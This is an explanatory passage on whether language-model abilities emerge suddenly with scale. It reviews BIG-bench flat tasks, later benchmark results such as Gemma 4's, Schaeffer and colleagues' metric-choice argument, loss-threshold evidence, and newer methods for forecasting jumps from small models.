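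### What happened to the flat tasks

Researchers could use the 45 flat tasks to test the prediction that more abilities would emerge. Wei and colleagues called tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence" and noted that the flat ones often required abstract reasoning, such as chess or difficult mathematics.

Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues, including Wei, built BIG-Bench Hard from 23 of the BIG-bench tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that they first removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores or an unsuitable metric, then removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. The resulting test had up to 250 questions from each subtask and 6,511 in total, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

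"Hard" here means that models had not beaten people, a much lower bar than "flat", which means that they had not beaten guessing. Only 6 of the 23 tasks come from the list of 45: multistep arithmetic, detecting formal fallacies, following navigation instructions, finding translation errors, tracking objects as people swap them, and working out who is lying in a chain of statements. Nine of the others were already labeled emergent in 2022.

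*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. This is good evidence that the six formerly flat tasks had become possible. If every task counts equally, a model with perfect scores on the other 17 would still need to average about 62 percent on these six to reach 90 percent overall, and guessing gives at most 50 percent on any of them. BIG-Bench Hard does not include the other 39 flat tasks, so the overall score is not evidence about them.

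*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* then raised the difficulty. The best model in the original evaluation answered 54.2 percent of all questions correctly. The benchmark's headline figure for that model was 44.8 percent because it is a harmonic mean, which low scores on individual tasks pull down more than they do an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90 and 10 percent have an ordinary average of 50 percent but a harmonic mean of 18 percent.

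Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results, measured as the share of all questions answered correctly, so they are comparable to the 54.2 percent. Its 31-billion-parameter model scores 74.4 percent. The strongest systems can probably do better, since that model ranked only 43rd in June 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's blind preferences between models.

| Model | Parameters | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, percent |
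|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 2.3B | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.5B | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 12B | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 74.4 |

Within the Gemma 4 family, scores rise steadily with size, by about 12 to 16 percentage points for each doubling of parameters, with no sign of a threshold. On the BIG-bench formula, these four models score 2.6, slightly below the 3 that a perfectly straight line would score. Scores also rise steadily with size on the older BIG-Bench Hard, where *T5Gemma 2* (2025) reports 10.0, 36.3 and 71.7 percent for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. These averages could hide jumps on single tasks, but they don't suggest that models would start solving the remaining hard tasks all at once.

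Size explains very little of the difference between the two generations. Gemma 4 31B has only 15 percent more parameters than Gemma 3 27B, which would add about 3 percentage points by the trend within Gemma 4, but it scored 55 points higher. Some of the remaining gain comes from letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Google DeepMind's model card marks the Gemma 3 result as "no think", while the Gemma 4 models used a thinking mode. Because the training and the thinking mode changed together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Scale in the broader sense may also have contributed, since Gemma 4 may have used more training computation per parameter.

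Some tasks were flat for reasons other than model size. Visual reasoning had the largest share of flat tasks, 8 out of 13, which Wei and colleagues explained by noting that language models were not designed for it. Contributors had to describe pictures in text, for example by drawing handwritten digits with keyboard characters. Gemma 4 accepts images as input, and even the 4.5-billion-parameter version scores 59.5 percent on MATH-Vision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures. Developers changed what the model could take in, and no one could have predicted that change from a curve of text-only models against training FLOPs, however many model sizes it included.

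## Tests of the claim: other metrics and new experiments

Accuracy counts only right answers, so a small model could be getting closer to them while its score stays flat. Wei and colleagues checked for this in the 2022 paper by plotting the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers beside the usual scores, for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores were flat and then rose. If the small models were making progress that the scores missed, the loss would fall while the scores were still flat, but if they were not improving at all, the loss would be flat too.

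The loss fell on all six tasks, even among models of up to 27 billion parameters that scored close to random. But the researchers could not use it to predict where the scores would rise. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent where the scores began to rise. On the three classification tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers changed together at first and separated only at the scale where accuracy improved.

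Loss on a multiple-choice question can fall while a model's accuracy stays at chance. If a model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 99 percent, its average loss is 2.31. A model that gives each option 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, but it is no more likely to choose the right answer. Wei and colleagues did find that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities.

### How a metric could create a jump

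In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric produces many of the published jumps. For tasks with written answers, the argument has four steps:

1. A model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)ᵅ, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one.
2. The probability of getting a single token right, p = exp(−loss), therefore rises smoothly.
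3. Exact match requires all L tokens of the answer to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of this is about pᴸ.
4. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

For an answer of five tokens, the two measures look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right, p | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
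|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row has one fewer wrong token than the row above. Exact match gains 3 percentage points at the first step and 42 at the last. A small test makes the curve look even flatter. On 100 questions, a model with p = 0.3 has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero. The test would need about 4,000 questions for the model to get ten right on average.

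The formula closely fits GPT-3's rise from 1 to 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition. Fitting the first three steps to the two smaller models gives a forecast of 79 percent for the largest, whatever the value of L. The match is partly luck, because the forecast drops to 64 percent if the smallest model's score is 2 percent instead of 1. It also relies on a formula that nobody had proposed for this purpose when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But the match shows that a smooth fall in loss is enough to produce a rise this steep.

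Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. In a long sum, for instance, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. They use the formula as an approximation that gives curves of the right shape.

Multiple-choice questions need a separate argument, because the model only has to choose one option. The metric used for them, multiple-choice grade, has a cut-off and gives no credit unless the correct option has the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability of the correct one is 45 percent in a small model, 49 percent in a larger one and 53 percent in the largest. The grades are then 0, 0 and 1. The cut-off explains this jump on a single question, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the cut-off at about the same model size. The cut-off alone does not explain why they would.

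### Re-scoring GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they had four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact match showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly as the models grew. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

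This is good evidence that the small models could do a little of the arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the improvement, because the researchers tested only four model sizes, the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, and they did not try to forecast its score from the others.

They found that at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence on the BIG-bench formula. More than 92 percent of the hand-labelled cases of emergence used exact match or multiple-choice grade. The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other tasks use the same two metrics, since a very common metric would account for most emergent tasks even if it had no effect on the shape of the curves.

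A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped on some tasks, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers re-scored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities.

Finally, they created jumps in the scores of image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the score stayed low and then rose sharply. They got similar curves from networks trained to classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

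Schaeffer and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions of the paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some" of them, and that nothing in the paper "should be interpreted as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities".

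### Jumps that the metric does not explain

Wei replied that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 isn't useful even if it earns partial credit. This is a fair reason to report exact match, and it applies to safety too, since a program that almost breaks into a computer does no damage. But the objection about forecasting remains. If token edit distance improves steadily in small models, a developer has a warning that exact match may soon rise, even if exact match is the score that matters.

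Wei's other examples are harder to explain by the choice of metric. On phonetic transliteration, the loss itself has a large kink, but Schaeffer and colleagues' argument assumes that the loss falls smoothly. On some other tasks, scores get worse over several model sizes before they rise sharply. Raising p to a power cannot turn a steady improvement into a decline, so those declines must have another cause.

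Wei and colleagues had also re-scored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit for written answers, and the scores still jumped at the same scale. The metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that both are sharp metrics. BLEU, for example, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. In their simulations, a small increase in the error rate per token caused a steep drop in either metric. This considerably weakens the evidence from re-scoring, although the simulations did not cover BLEURT, the third metric Wei and colleagues used.

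The strongest evidence for real flat stretches comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss on the training text instead of by their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested each one about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 benchmarks.

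Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the benchmarks. Scores on the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each) stayed near random until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The metric alone cannot account for the difference, because scores also improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with the same multiple-choice format and scoring as MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks where improvement came late are harder.

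Du and colleagues also re-scored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, a measure with no cut-off. This measure also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options 25 percent. A model that is always certain of the same option gets a worse score, 1.5, so the Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at answering the questions. They think that the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA have the same flaw, and estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline on those tasks.

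Each of the three larger models had dozens of test points, so gaps between model sizes cannot explain these flat stretches either. The results support a modest form of the 2022 claim, in which an ability is absent and then present, but they do not support a sudden leap, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to one set of training text and one way of dividing it into tokens. A developer who knew the threshold could work out when a model would reach it, because loss is predictable, but Du and colleagues found it by training models past it.

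### Luck in training

Some jumps may depend on chance. Before training, a random seed sets the network's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 paper, reports experiments in which the same small network was trained many times with different seeds. On artificial tasks that required networks to handle longer sequences than they had seen in training, performance improved steadily with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. At a given size, runs tended to either succeed or fail, with few in between.

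Suppose a successful training run scores 95 percent and a failed one 5 percent, and the share of successful runs rises in equal steps from 10 to 90 percent over five model sizes. The average score then also rises in equal steps, from 14 to 86 percent. But a developer who trains only one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, at a size that depends partly on the random seed. Developers of large models rarely train the same model twice, so the 2022 curves cannot show how much of their shape came from the seed.

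### Forecasting the rise from small models

Wei conceded in 2023 that a smooth measure would be very significant if it could predict the scores that people care about. He suggested testing this by using small models to forecast a large model's loss, then converting that loss into exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. He had seen no substantial evidence that this would work. The conversion is the difficult part, because small models that all score at chance do not show how accuracy will rise as the loss falls.

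One way round this is to make the small models better at the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that after fine-tuning on a task, models start to beat chance at a higher loss, which means that weaker models can do it. More fine-tuning examples move the starting point further. They described accuracy as flat until the loss drops below a point E and rising in a straight line after that, with

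E = k × (log D)ᵅ + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the results. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" fitted a formula for the loss at which scores begin to rise, using partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, GSM8K and two other benchmarks, the forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. The first model past the threshold took 4.3 times as much compute as a successful forecast needed on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on GSM8K, and about twice as much on the other two.

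An error of 0.1 in loss can still mean a large error in model size. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 family, Snell and colleagues calculated that reducing the loss by 0.15 would require increasing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. They predicted that the family would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at that size, but no such model existed to test the prediction.

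Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for trends hidden where the overall score stays flat. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, their probabilities on easy questions improved, then got worse, then improved again. On hard questions they got worse and then improved. The early trends roughly cancelled out, which left the overall score flat. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't" flow. Small models gave one of their highest probabilities to an option that would be right without the negation, and their lowest to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses. This may also explain why some of Wei's curves fall before they rise.

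Wu and Lo forecast the rise by fitting separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaging them and converting the result to accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and Persian questions, this method came closer to the later scores than fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy. It is less convincing as an advance forecast, because they identified the threshold by eye from the full curve and chose curve types to fit the shapes they had seen. Sorting the questions by difficulty may also have exaggerated the pattern, since they ranked them by the results of the same small models whose trends they then plotted.

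*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the best forecasts so far. The researchers keep the metric and make the questions easier by giving models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden. In another method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the small model writes. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that score near zero without it. More help affects scores much as more training compute does, so the researchers could fit one S-shaped formula to both, then set the help to zero to forecast the score without help.

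They tested this on GSM8K with a family of models that differed in training compute. They applied the stronger-model method using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, a thousand times more. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores was off by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

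This largely meets Wei's challenge in practice, though by changing the questions rather than finding a smoother metric. Anyone who had only the small models' ordinary scores would have seen the 25.9 percent as an unpredictable rise. However, the method needs a worked solution to every question, and its most accurate version needs a model that can already use those solutions well. Van Adrichem and colleagues also excluded from their main results any combination of model family and benchmark in which every model scored zero. Those results therefore do not show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear, which matters if developers are to use it as a warning of dangerous abilities.

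Random variation between small models limits any such forecast. The GSM8K forecasts had an average error of 10.2 points with only the original training run at each level of compute. Adding runs with other seeds and at two more levels of compute cut the error to 3.3 points. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are also unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They could not reliably fit a scaling law even for loss when they tried 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they could with 256. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss, and they cite an earlier study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably.
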